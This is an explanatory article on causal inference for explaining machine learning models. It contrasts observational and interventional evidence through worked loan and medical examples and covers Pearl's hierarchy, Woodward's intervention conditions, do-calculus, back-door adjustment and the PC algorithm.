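# Interventional and observational causal explanation of machine learning models

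## What is the difference between observing a model and intervening on it?

A machine learning model is a computer program that takes inputs, such as the fields of a loan application or the pixels of an image, and returns an output. Its behaviour comes largely from training, which adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. Because nobody wrote by hand the rule that connects inputs to outputs, people who depend on an output often want to know why the model gave it. Researchers in explainable AI try to answer that question.

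An investigator looking for evidence to explain a model can observe it, collecting inputs and outputs from ordinary use and looking for patterns, or intervene on it, deliberately changing something and watching what happens to the output. The two methods can give different answers about the same model, and causal inference is the discipline that studies the difference. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, define the discipline by its concern with the consequences of interventions, and add that it needs assumptions that a study of associations does not. Causal inference has several formal frameworks. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the causal foundations of explainable AI, adopts structural causal models because they cover mechanisms, interventions and hypothetical alternatives in one formalism.

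### Structural causal models and causal graphs

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the outside influences. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write each equation in the form

v ← f(pa, u)

where *pa* stands for the direct causes of the variable inside the model (its "parents") and *u* for influences from outside. Factors outside the model fix the *u* values, and all the randomness comes from them.

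*Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) explains that a structural equation is an assignment, which programmers often write ":=", and that an assignment runs one way. If rain makes mud, the structural equation linking them means that rain determines mud and that shovelling mud does not affect the weather. Ordinary algebra doesn't capture this direction, because the same equation could equally well be solved for rain. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) remarks that a few decades ago scientists had no way to write down the obvious fact that mud does not cause rain.

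A causal graph is a diagram of the equations, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. It has no cycles unless the writer states otherwise.

Consider a small lending business. Applicants live in postcode 0 or postcode 1 with equal probability. Income is either low (0) or high (1), and it equals the postcode 90% of the time. The loan model receives both facts and approves an application exactly when the postcode is 1. In equations:

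- Postcode := the result of a fair coin toss
- Income := Postcode with probability 0.9, otherwise the opposite value
- Approve := Postcode

The graph has arrows from postcode to income and from postcode to approval. It has no arrow from income to approval because the model's rule does not use the income field, even though the form includes it.

Postcode is a confounder here, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. It may also be a latent variable, one that affects the system but is absent from the data or from the explanation. For example, if an auditor receives a file with incomes and decisions but no postcodes, the confounder is latent, and the file will show a strong relationship between income and approval but nothing that explains it. Karimi warns that an analyst who cannot see the common cause may wrongly infer a direct causal link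 between its two effects.

### Setting a variable from outside

Suppose 1,000 applicants match the stated proportions exactly. Of the 500 in postcode 1, 450 have a high income and 50 have a low one. In postcode 0 the figures are reversed. The model therefore approves 450 of the 500 people with a high income and 50 of the 500 with a low income. This gives P(approve | income high) = 0.9 and P(approve | income low) = 0.1, where the vertical bar means "among cases in which". These probabilities come from the observational distribution, which describes the variables when nobody intervenes to set any of them.

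An auditor with only these numbers could reasonably suspect that high income makes the model more likely to approve an application. To test this, the auditor can set the income field to "high" on all 1,000 applications and run the model again. The model still approves the 500 applicants from postcode 1 and rejects the rest. Setting every income to "low" gives the same result. Therefore P(approve | do(income high)) = P(approve | do(income low)) = 0.5, and income has no effect on the decision.

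The notation do(X = x) stands for an intervention. It sets X to x from outside, which cuts X off from its usual causes and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the equations, the line for income disappears and a constant takes its place. In the graph, the arrow into income goes:

```
Before:                        After do(Income = high):

Postcode ---> Income           Postcode        Income = high
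    |                              |
    +-------> Approve              +-------> Approve
```

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the operation both as substituting one assignment for another and as removing all incoming edges from a node. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) examines how closely the two views match when a graph contains arrows that the equations do not use, as the loan graph would if someone drew an arrow for every field on the form. Bareinboim and colleagues trace the idea of replacing equations, which is older than the notation, to econometrics in the 1940s. They report that Pearl credits the connection with graphs to a slide in a 1991 lecture by Peter Spirtes.

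The observational and interventional answers are both averages of the model's approval rate across postcodes. The model approves everyone in postcode 1 and no one in postcode 0. Observation weights the postcodes by their shares among high-income applicants, giving 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Intervention weights them by their shares in the whole population, giving 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The weights differ because a high income is evidence about where an applicant lives when we observe it, but not when we enter it into the form ourselves.

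Observation can suggest an effect where none exists, as in the loan example, and it can also suggest the wrong direction for a real effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical population in which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Most resistant patients have a symptom, hypertension, that nobody else has, and doctors who see it usually prescribe a drug. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Among patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't, because most of the patients who take it are resistant. But if everyone received the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would.

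### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he associates with seeing, doing and imagining. Each level has its own notation, and the answer for the loan model is different at each.

Association is the lowest level. For example, the model approves applicants with high incomes with conditional probability P(approve | income high) = 0.9. Records of past decisions are enough to compute this.

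The next level is intervention. If somebody set every applicant's income to high, the probability that the model approves would be P(approve | do(income high)) = 0.5.

The highest level concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened in one particular case had something been different, with all else about the case held fixed. Suppose the model has rejected an applicant with a low income, and we want to know whether it would have approved the same applicant with a high income. Karimi describes the standard three-step calculation. First, we use the facts of the case to infer the outside influences. Here, the postcode must be 0 because the model rejected this person. Second, we set income to high. Third, we run the equations forward with everything else in place. The postcode is still 0, so the model rejects the applicant again. This applicant's probability of approval is therefore 0,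 although the same change applied to the whole population gives 0.5. The population figure mixes applicants whom the model would approve at any income with applicants whom it would reject at any income, and we know from the rejection that this applicant is in the second group.

The levels are in this order because, according to Pearl, a model sufficient for answering counterfactual questions is also sufficient for answering the other two kinds. The reverse does not hold, since observations alone generally don't determine the effects of interventions, and even experiments don't determine most counterfactuals about people. In the drug example, Bareinboim and colleagues calculate from their equations that about 2% of the patients who died untreated would have lived with the drug. They point out that no conceivable experiment could measure this figure directly, because nobody can bring those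 patients back and give them the drug.

An auditor can run a rejected application through a loan model again with one field changed. If the model is deterministic, the new output is the counterfactual decision, the one the model would have made had that field been different. The rerun doesn't show how the applicant's life would have gone had the applicant been different in that respect.

### The world and the computation

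There are therefore two causal systems, the world that produced the data and the computation that leads from the model's inputs to its output. Explanations of models often conflate them. Karimi treats "Why are most successful applicants male?" as a question about the world, and questions about a model's architecture or the weight it gives to a feature as questions about the model. The loan graph above includes both systems, with an arrow from postcode to income that describes the world and an arrow from postcode to approval that describes the program.

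Cause and effect can run in opposite directions in a model and in the world it describes. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the example of a program that recognises handwritten digits. In the world, a person intends to write a 7, and that intention guides the hand that produces the image. The program predicts the intended digit, which is a cause of the pixels. They call this anticausal prediction and describe it as ubiquitous in machine learning. Inside the program the direction is reversed, because the program computes its answer from the pixels. Altering enough pixels can change the answer from 7 to 1, but it does not change which digit the writer intended.

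*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes the separation formal by distinguishing the true features of an object from the corresponding numbers entered into the algorithm. In ordinary use, each true feature determines its input, and the inputs together determine the output. An intervention on an input cuts the arrow from the true feature to that input, so the input can be set to "high income" for a person who is poor. The inputs count as causes of the output because the program calculates the output from them, whatever the causal relations among the true features. The output here is the program's prediction, not the fact it predicts.

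A model's computation is also far easier to study than the world. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) points out that every variable in a model can be inspected, and that freely choosing an input is already an intervention. These interventions study the model's own causal structure, which has no a priori connection to the structure of the world.

Some apparent disagreements in the literature arise because researchers don't specify whether a causal claim is about the model or the world it predicts. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) consider the usual procedure of switching one feature from 0 to 1, holding the other features constant, and recording the change in the prediction. They call this change "inherently association-based", which seems to contradict Janzing and colleagues. In their example,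 a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will predict more drownings when someone raises the sales figure, even though selling ice cream doesn't cause drownings. The sales figure causes the prediction but not the deaths, so both descriptions are right about the system they describe.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that a feature has a non-zero average effect on the prediction exactly when it is a direct cause of the real outcome, provided that the data reflect the causal graph faithfully, the model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data precisely, no variables are unobserved, and no feature is a consequence of the outcome. These conditions are demanding, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved variables are common in practice. Most explanations of a model's output come with no such guarantee. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of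 methods that divide a prediction into contributions from each feature, finds that most of these methods compute associational quantities, and that mistaking these quantities for causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

### Input, world and internal interventions

"Changing the income" can refer to more than one experiment. An input intervention changes a value the model receives and leaves the other inputs as they are, as the auditor did by overwriting the income field on 1,000 forms. A world intervention changes a real-world variable, so the effects also reach the model's other inputs.

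*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows how much changing a model's input can differ from changing the same quantity in the world. Its example is a loan model that adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If only the salary input changes, it must rise by $25,000, to $100,000. But people in the example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance. A raise of $10,000 is then enough, because it adds $3,000 in savings, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is $225,000.

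In the postcode example, changing people's real income has the same effect on approvals as overwriting the income field, because income doesn't affect anything else the model receives. If income affected postcode instead of the reverse, with richer people choosing to live in postcode 1, the auditor's records would look the same but the two interventions would have different effects. Raising everybody's real income would lift approvals to 90%, while overwriting the income field would still leave them at 50%.

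The remaining kind of intervention takes place inside the model. A neural network computes its output in layers, and the values it produces between input and output are called activations. An internal intervention overwrites an activation during a run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims about language models, gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. A researcher replaces the activations h at some layer with a chosen value h̃, written do(h := h̃), and compares how often the model refuses with and without the replacement. The graph surgery is the same as before, in that the replaced activations no longer depend on the earlier layers, while the later layers compute from h̃. If the refusal rate changes, the replacement affects refusal under the conditions tested, but Joshi and colleagues caution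 that this does not identify the altered layer as the mechanism of refusal.

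## Why are interventions treated as the main source of causal knowledge?

In the loan example we knew the equations, so we could work out what overwriting the income field would do. Investigators usually start with data and have to find the equations. Without further assumptions, they can't tell from the data which equations are right, because models with different causal arrows can produce the same distribution.

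### Three models, one distribution

Take two variables, X and Y, and write N(m, v) for a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and variance v.

- Model 1: X ~ N(0, 1) and Y := X + N(0, 1). Here X causes Y.
- Model 2: Y ~ N(0, 2) and X := Y/2 + N(0, 1/2). Here Y causes X.
- Model 3: U ~ N(0, 1), X := U and Y := U + N(0, 1). Here a latent variable U causes both, and neither X nor Y affects the other.

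The means, the variances and the covariance, which measures how far two variables move together, fix a joint normal distribution completely. In all three models both means are 0, the variance of X is 1, the variance of Y is 2 and the covariance is 1. In Model 2, for instance, the variance of X is a quarter of Y's variance plus 1/2, which makes 1, and the covariance is half of Y's variance, which is also 1. An analyst could collect records for ever and have no reason to prefer one model to another. Experiments separate them at once:

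| | Mean of Y when X happens to be 2 | Mean of Y under do(X = 2) | Mean of X under do(Y = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Setting X to 2 in Model 1 leaves the equation for Y in place, so the mean of Y becomes 2. In Model 2, the same intervention deletes the equation for X and leaves Y's distribution around 0 unchanged. In Model 3, it cuts X off from U, but Y still depends on U, whose mean is 0. An experiment on X therefore distinguishes Model 1 from the other two, and an experiment on Y distinguishes Model 2 from Model 3.

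Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, makes a general argument from examples of this kind. Suppose a formula took the observational distribution as input and returned the effect of setting X. These models share an observational distribution but differ in that effect, so the formula would have to return different answers for the same input, which is a contradiction. A larger dataset would not help, because the formula already has the exact distribution. Thomas adds that arbitrarily flexible neural networks face the same limit.

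Algebra can produce the same ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* starts from the equations Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, in which Y is a cause of Z. Substituting the first into the second gives Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The new pair of equations has the same solutions and implies the same correlations among X, Y and Z, but Y no longer appears in the equation for Z. The two systems differ only in what they imply about Z under an intervention on Y.

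### Chains, forks and colliders

With three or more variables, observations can reveal part of a causal graph through conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one doesn't help us predict the other.

Suppose education affects income and income affects savings, forming the chain education → income → savings. Education and savings are correlated, but the correlation disappears among people with the same income. The same pattern would appear if income were a confounder affecting both education and savings, forming the fork education ← income → savings.

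A collider, in which two arrows meet at a common effect, has the opposite pattern. Imagine a lender that approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have a guarantor, and the two are unrelated. Among approved applicants, the two are related, because two thirds have a guarantor overall, but all of those with a low income do, since they had no other way to qualify.

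Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent. The chain, the same chain with both arrows reversed and the fork are Markov equivalent to one another, but not to the collider. An experiment that changed people's education would affect savings in the first chain but not in the reversed chain or the fork. *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (2024) treats it as well known that observational data identify a graph only up to its Markov equivalence class, and explains that going further takes either extra assumptions or interventions.

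The number of arrow directions that the independences leave undetermined depends on the graph. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) point out in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that a collider is easy to discover when no arrow directly connects its two causes. If every pair of variables in a graph is connected by an arrow, no such collider exists, and the independences do not determine the direction of any arrow.

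### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues show that the problem in these examples is general. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns Pearl's three levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals. For a given structural causal model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with the given model at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. If intervention collapsed to association, correlations would be enough to answer every question about interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the levels stay distinct for almost every structural causal model.

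"Almost every" here means that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability 0 of being one of them. The exceptions all concern the step from intervention to counterfactuals. Intervention never collapses to association, because for any model there is another with the same observational distribution but different effects. The theorem covers models without cycles that have finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values.

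Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models of treatment and recovery that produce the same records but differ in what happens when everybody is treated. In the first, separate fair coins decide who receives the treatment and who recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In the second, each patient has two hidden coins, and doctors treat the patients whose coins match. Patients whose first coin is 1 always recover, those with two 0s never do, and those with a 0 followed by a 1 recover only if treated. Doctors ordinarily never treat this last group, because their coins don't match. In both models, the records show each combination of treatment and recovery in a quarter of patients. Treating everybody leaves the recovery rate at 50% in the first model but raises it to 75% in the second, because the patients who need the treatment to recover now receive it.

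Experiments cannot answer every causal question. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) describe a case with two fair coins, X and a hidden one, in which Y is 1 exactly when the coins match. The probability that Y is 1 is 50% whichever value X is set to, so an experiment on a population finds no effect. Yet in every individual case, changing X would have changed Y. Ibeling and Icard, who also worked on the original theorem, prove that statistical evidence cannot verify any assumption that would generally let an analyst infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones, even if the analyst knows the order in which the variables occur.

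None of this makes observational data useless for causal questions. An analyst who already knows the causal graph, and has measured every common cause, can compute the effect of an intervention from observations. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, give the rule, known as the truncated factorisation:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(s)) = the product of P(xᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable outside S

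Here S is the set of variables that the intervention fixes, s is their new values and *pa*ᵢ is the direct causes of xᵢ. In their example, the season affects both rainfall and how long a farmer runs a sprinkler, and rain and the sprinkler together make a pavement slippery. The observational distribution is P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(slippery | sprinkler, rain). If somebody fixes the sprinkler's running time, P(sprinkler | season) drops out and the other factors remain. But the rule works only if the arrows are causal. Kaddour and colleagues warn that a factorisation can fit the observations and still fail when somebody intervenes on a variable.

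Knowing a system's structure can even make the levels coincide for some questions. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) presents a causal model of language models in which observational, interventional and counterfactual probabilities all take the same form if the analyst conditions only on the root variable. The root has no causes inside the model, so nothing can confound it. The equality comes from these systems' unusual structure, but the three kinds of probability still differ in meaning.

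### Woodward's conditions on an intervention

Philosophers have developed manipulability theories of causation, which hold that if C causes E, manipulating C in the right way changes E. The right way is hard to define. In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price appealed to the free action of an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases in which free action is not enough. An experimenter may freely set a barometer's dial, but only after checking the atmospheric pressure, so the dial still predicts storms without causing them. Or a doctor may freely give patients a useless drug, and they may recover because receiving any treatment has a placebo effect.

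The philosopher James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), replaces the free agent with conditions on the change itself. On his account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y in the circumstances of interest. To explain an outcome causally is to show how it would have differed under interventions on the factors that produced it. A process I counts as an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

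1. I alone determines X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. The useless drug fails this condition.
3. I does not itself result from anything that affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The barometer dial fails this one.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

The conditions rule out some experiments that look sound. Suppose the loan auditor types "high" into the income field of every form from postcode 1 and "low" into every form from postcode 0. The model will approve all the "high" forms and reject all the "low" ones, although it ignores income. The experiment fails the third condition because the auditor chose the new values by postcode, which affects the decision without going through income. It therefore provides no evidence about income's effect on the decision.

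Randomisation is the usual way to meet that condition, since a coin toss is unrelated to the other causes of the outcome. Eberhardt and Scheines list three advantages of randomisation in *Interventions and Causal Inference*. A correlation between the randomised variable and any variable not intervened on cannot come from a latent common cause. The experimenter learns the direction of causation. The randomised variable also has a known distribution, which helps in estimating the strength of the effect. Randomisation does not ensure the second condition, which is why drug trials give the comparison group a dummy pill.

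### How many experiments does a graph take?

Randomising a variable also hides its causes, because it cuts the arrows into that variable in the causal graph. If an experimenter randomises income and finds it unrelated to education, either education has no effect on income or the experiment suppressed the effect. Finding the whole graph therefore takes a series of experiments, and Eberhardt and colleagues worked out how many are needed.

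If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to identify any causal graph over N variables, where N is more than 2. In the worst case, fewer are not enough, even if each experiment is chosen using the results of earlier ones. Eberhardt and colleagues work through a case with three variables, for which there are 25 possible graphs. In the true graph, V₂ affects V₁ and both affect V₃. Randomising V₁ shows that V₁ and V₂ each have an arrow to V₃. This leaves two possible graphs, one with an arrow from V₂ to V₁ and one without. Randomising V₂ then shows that it affects V₁.

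If each experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, independently of one another, the number of experiments for N variables falls to ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 1,000 variables, that is 10 experiments instead of 999.

The experimenter needs fewer experiments because each one tests many pairs of variables at once. For each pair, one experiment must randomise one variable and leave the other alone, to see whether an arrow runs from the first to the second. Another must either do the reverse or leave both alone. Suppose there are eight variables, numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable and not the other.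 But all three experiments randomise variable 111, so the experimenter can't learn from them what affects it. A fourth round, in which the experimenter only observes, supplies the missing information.

The number of experiments needed rises again when practical limits restrict how many variables each one can randomise. If an experiment can randomise at most k of the N variables, with k below N/2, the worst case is (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k experiments. For 64 variables and a limit of eight per experiment, this gives 19 experiments, compared with 63 when each experiment randomises a single variable and 7 when there is no limit.

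All of these results assume that there are no latent common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in how cases enter the sample. They also assume faithfulness, which means that the independences in the data match those in the graph, with no effects that happen to cancel out. Because they also assume that each experiment reveals the independences without sampling error, they give the number of experiments needed but not the number of cases in each. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that, with latent common causes, N single-target experiments or 2 log₂ N multiple-target ones would still identify the causal relations among the recorded variables.

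Eberhardt and Scheines contrast randomisation with "parametric" interventions, which shift a variable but leave its usual causes in place, such as adding $10,000 a year to people's existing incomes. Because these interventions remove no arrows from the causal graph, the experimenter can apply them to many variables at once without losing information, and one experiment can identify the whole graph. However, the analysis needs more data, and the interventions don't remove the influence of latent common causes. Eberhardt and Scheines show two graphs with latent causes that experimenters cannot distinguish using parametric interventions on all three recorded variables.

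Experiments that leave out latent variables can fail to identify the causal structure. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* constructs two models that agree in every possible experiment on the variables x, y and z. An experiment that also sets two further variables reveals that x directly causes z.

### Can observation do the same work?

Some observational data do show which way an arrow points. For example, Model 1 could use coin tosses instead of normal distributions, so that X is +1 or −1 and Y is X plus another independent +1 or −1. The variances and the covariance would stay the same.

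If an analyst supposes that X causes Y and subtracts X from Y, the remainder is noise of +1 or −1 whatever the value of X. If the analyst supposes that Y causes X, the best straight-line prediction of X is Y/2. Subtracting that from X leaves 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and +1 or −1 when Y is 0. Noise from outside should not depend on the supposed cause, so the analyst has a reason to reject this direction. If X and the noise were normally distributed, the remainder would be independent of the supposed cause in both directions, and this test could not tell them apart.

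Ibeling and Icard report that observations alone can identify every causal model with continuous variables, linear functions, noise that is not normally distributed, and outside influences that are independent of each other. Nonlinear functions with added noise also usually leave an asymmetry between cause and effect in the data, which some discovery algorithms use.

The weak point is the assumption about outside influences. If Model 3 uses the same coins, with X := U and Y := U plus a second toss, it produces exactly the same data as the coin version of Model 1. The data count against Y causing X, but they are compatible with X having no effect on Y. The analyst has to rule out the latent variable U on other grounds, whereas randomising X would show whether it affects Y.

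Natural experiments pose a different challenge because they yield causal knowledge without a researcher intervening. Suppose a lottery pays its winners $10,000 a year and an economist later compares winners with losers. The economist only observes, but the lottery works like a parametric intervention. Eberhardt and Scheines note that such interventions closely resemble the instrumental variables economists use, which are outside influences that affect the outcome only through the supposed cause.

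Woodward's conditions do not require a human to perform the intervention, so this is less of an exception than it seems. The lottery does not determine anyone's whole income, so it does not fully meet the first condition, but the economist's conclusion still depends on the second and third. An experimenter in a laboratory can arrange for these to hold, whereas the economist has to argue that the draw was fair and that winning affects the outcome only through income.

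### Causes nobody can change, and the charge of circularity

People cannot manipulate some causes, such as the moon's gravity, which causes the tides. Menzies and Price discuss another example, the friction between continental plates that caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. They argue that seismologists can manipulate small simulations that resemble the plates in the relevant respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a simulation resembles the plates in this sense only if the same causal processes operate in both, so the argument presupposes the idea of causation it was supposed to explain.

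Interventionists can better reply that their claim is about what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone could carry it out. Using a physical theory, we can coherently describe a change in the moon's orbit and predict the resulting tides. This reply preserves their account of what causal claims mean, but it somewhat weakens the idea that interventions are the main source of causal knowledge, because in these cases the knowledge comes from the theory and the evidence for it.

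Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* describes a harder case, a causal relation for which no intervention meets the usual interventionist standard. Eberhardt considers several ways of changing the standard and concludes that each loses something that made interventionism attractive.

Critics also find the account circular, because Woodward defines causation in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. Interventionists accept that they have not reduced causation to something non-causal. They deny that the circle is vicious, because the conditions on an intervention do not include the causal relation being tested. To learn whether the income field affects the loan decision, the auditor must know that typing changes the field and does not affect the decision by any other route, but does not need to know in advance whether income matters.

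The account also has consequences that conflict with rival theories, so it is not empty. It implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause the plant's death, since watering it would have changed the outcome. The failure is not a cause under theories that require a cause to pass energy or momentum to its effect.

### Interventions that hit more than their target

Real interventions are often less precise than the ones in the definitions. The gene-editing tool CRISPR can cut a genome at unintended sites, and a psychologist who tries to change one mental state is likely to change others. *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* gives the two usual names for such interventions, "off-target" and "fat-hand".

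Interventions can produce a convincing wrong answer. Suppose Model 3 is true, and an experimenter who sets X to 2 also accidentally adds 2 to Y. The mean of Y rises to 2, as Model 1 predicts, so the experimenter wrongly concludes that X causes Y. Eberhardt and Scheines warn that their results on how many experiments are needed do not hold in general when one manipulation changes two variables together.

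Researchers can sometimes correct for the problem by treating the targets as unknown. According to *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (2019), algorithms that assume known targets generally do not converge on the right answer when there are off-target effects. The paper also proves that, in its setting, just as much of the graph is identifiable when the targets are unknown. Its algorithm infers the targets and the graph together from a mixture of observational and interventional data.

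In studies of machine learning models, the risk depends on what the intervention changes. An auditor can compare the original loan form with the altered one and see that only the income field is different. A researcher who overwrites an activation also knows exactly which numbers changed, but those numbers may carry several kinds of information.

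## Which methods infer causes from interventions, and which from observations?

Some causal inference methods use a given causal graph to compute an effect, while others try to find the graph. Either kind can work from observations alone, but the analyst then has to rely on assumptions in place of experiments.

### Back-door adjustment

Suppose a lender offers its borrowers a budgeting course. People who have defaulted before are more likely to take the course and less likely to repay. The lender has records for 1,000 borrowers:

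| Earlier default | Took the course | Of these, repaid | Did not take it | Of these, repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (400 people) | 300 | 180 (60%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| No (600 people) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 500 | 400 (80%) |
| Everyone | 400 | 270 (67.5%) | 600 | 450 (75%) |

Overall, people who took the course repaid less often. Within each group, they repaid more often, by 10 percentage points. Back-door adjustment averages the rates within the groups, weighting each group by its share of the whole population:

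P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here *x* is whether a borrower takes the course, *y* is whether they repay, and *z* is whether they have defaulted before. If everybody took the course, 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 90% = 78% would repay. If nobody did, 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 80% = 68% would repay.

Back-door adjustment for the effect of X on Y needs observational data and enough of the causal graph to choose the adjustment variables Z. *Causal bootstrapping* (Little and Badawy, 2020) states the back-door criterion, which requires that Z include no effect of X and that Z block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its effects is in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, Z "d-separates" them, which implies that they are independent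 given Z.

The direct causes of X always satisfy the criterion, provided the analyst has measured them all. Adjusting for more variables can introduce bias, because adjusting for a collider opens a path that was blocked. Every group in the data must also include both people who took the course and people who didn't.

The same correction can change what a machine learning model learns. Little and Badawy trained a classifier to tell the digits 2 and 6 apart on images in which brightness was a common cause of the label and the pixels. The classifier reached 96% accuracy on new images with the same confounding, but 58% on images in which brightness and digit were independent. They then resampled the training images, weighting each by one over the probability of its label given its brightness. If 90% of bright images were 6s, for example, a bright 2 would count nine times as much as a bright 6.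 A classifier trained on the resampled images scored above 90% on the confounded images and had similar accuracy on the unconfounded ones.

### The three rules of do-calculus

When no measured variables satisfy the back-door criterion, the effect may still be computable from observational data. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do(·), given the causal graph. The aim is to remove every do(·), which leaves only observational probabilities. In these rules, X, Y, Z and W are disjoint sets of variables, and X and W may be empty.

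1. An observation can be dropped if it is irrelevant: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w). This holds if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.
2. An intervention can be replaced by an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w). This holds if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z. Only back-door paths from Z then remain, so the condition means that nothing confounds Z and Y.
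3. An intervention can be dropped if it has no effect: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w). This holds if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into any member of Z that has no effect on W.

The standard example is smoking (X), which deposits tar in the lungs (M), which causes cancer (Y). A latent genetic factor affects both smoking and cancer, so back-door adjustment is impossible. Suppose that smoking affects cancer only through tar and that the genetic factor does not affect tar directly. The derivation then runs as follows:

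- P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | do(x)) P(y | do(x), m), by ordinary probability.
- P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x), by rule 2, because the only back-door path from smoking to tar passes through cancer, which is a collider.
- P(y | do(x), m) = P(y | do(x), do(m)) by rule 2, and this equals P(y | do(m)) by rule 3, because once we set the tar, smoking no longer affects cancer.
- P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′), by back-door adjustment for smoking.

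Putting the pieces together gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

Everything on the right comes from observations, although the confounder never appears in the data.

The three rules of do-calculus are complete. If the graph and the observational distribution fix an effect uniquely, some sequence of the rules will find the formula. If no sequence works, two models exist with the same graph and the same observational distribution but different effects, so no other derivation from them could succeed. *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (Caetano, Arone and Maciel, 2026) describes the ID algorithm, which returns a formula without do(·) whenever one exists, so an analyst doesn't need to search for the sequence by hand. The formula can still be wrong if the graph is wrong. An unidentifiable effect may also become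 identifiable if the analyst adds an assumption the graph doesn't express, such as linearity.

Even when an effect can't be identified, the data can still bound it. The auditor's file of 1,000 loan decisions contained no postcodes. The model approved 450 of the 500 applicants with a high income, and setting everyone's income field to "high" would not change its decisions on those 500. The auditor can't tell from the file what would happen to the other 500, so the approval rate under do(income high) could be anywhere from 45% to 95%, and it is actually 50%.

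### The PC algorithm

All of this presupposes a graph. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, looks for one in observational data. It assumes that the graph has no cycles, that no latent variable is a common cause of two recorded ones, and that the data are faithful to the graph. It then works in four steps:

1. Draw an undirected edge between every pair of variables.
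2. Remove the edge between two variables if they are independent, or independent given some set of their neighbours. Start with small sets and record the one that separated the pair.
3. Wherever two unconnected variables A and B have a common neighbour C, check the set that separated them. If C is not in it, C is a collider, so point both arrows at C.
4. Direct any remaining edge if the opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

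For the lender that approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, PC starts with a triangle connecting income, guarantor and approval. It removes the edge between income and guarantor because they are independent without conditioning on anything, so their separating set is empty. It keeps the other two edges because the variables they connect are dependent in every test. Approval is connected to both income and guarantor but is not in their separating set, so PC orients the edges as income → approval ← guarantor, which is the true graph.

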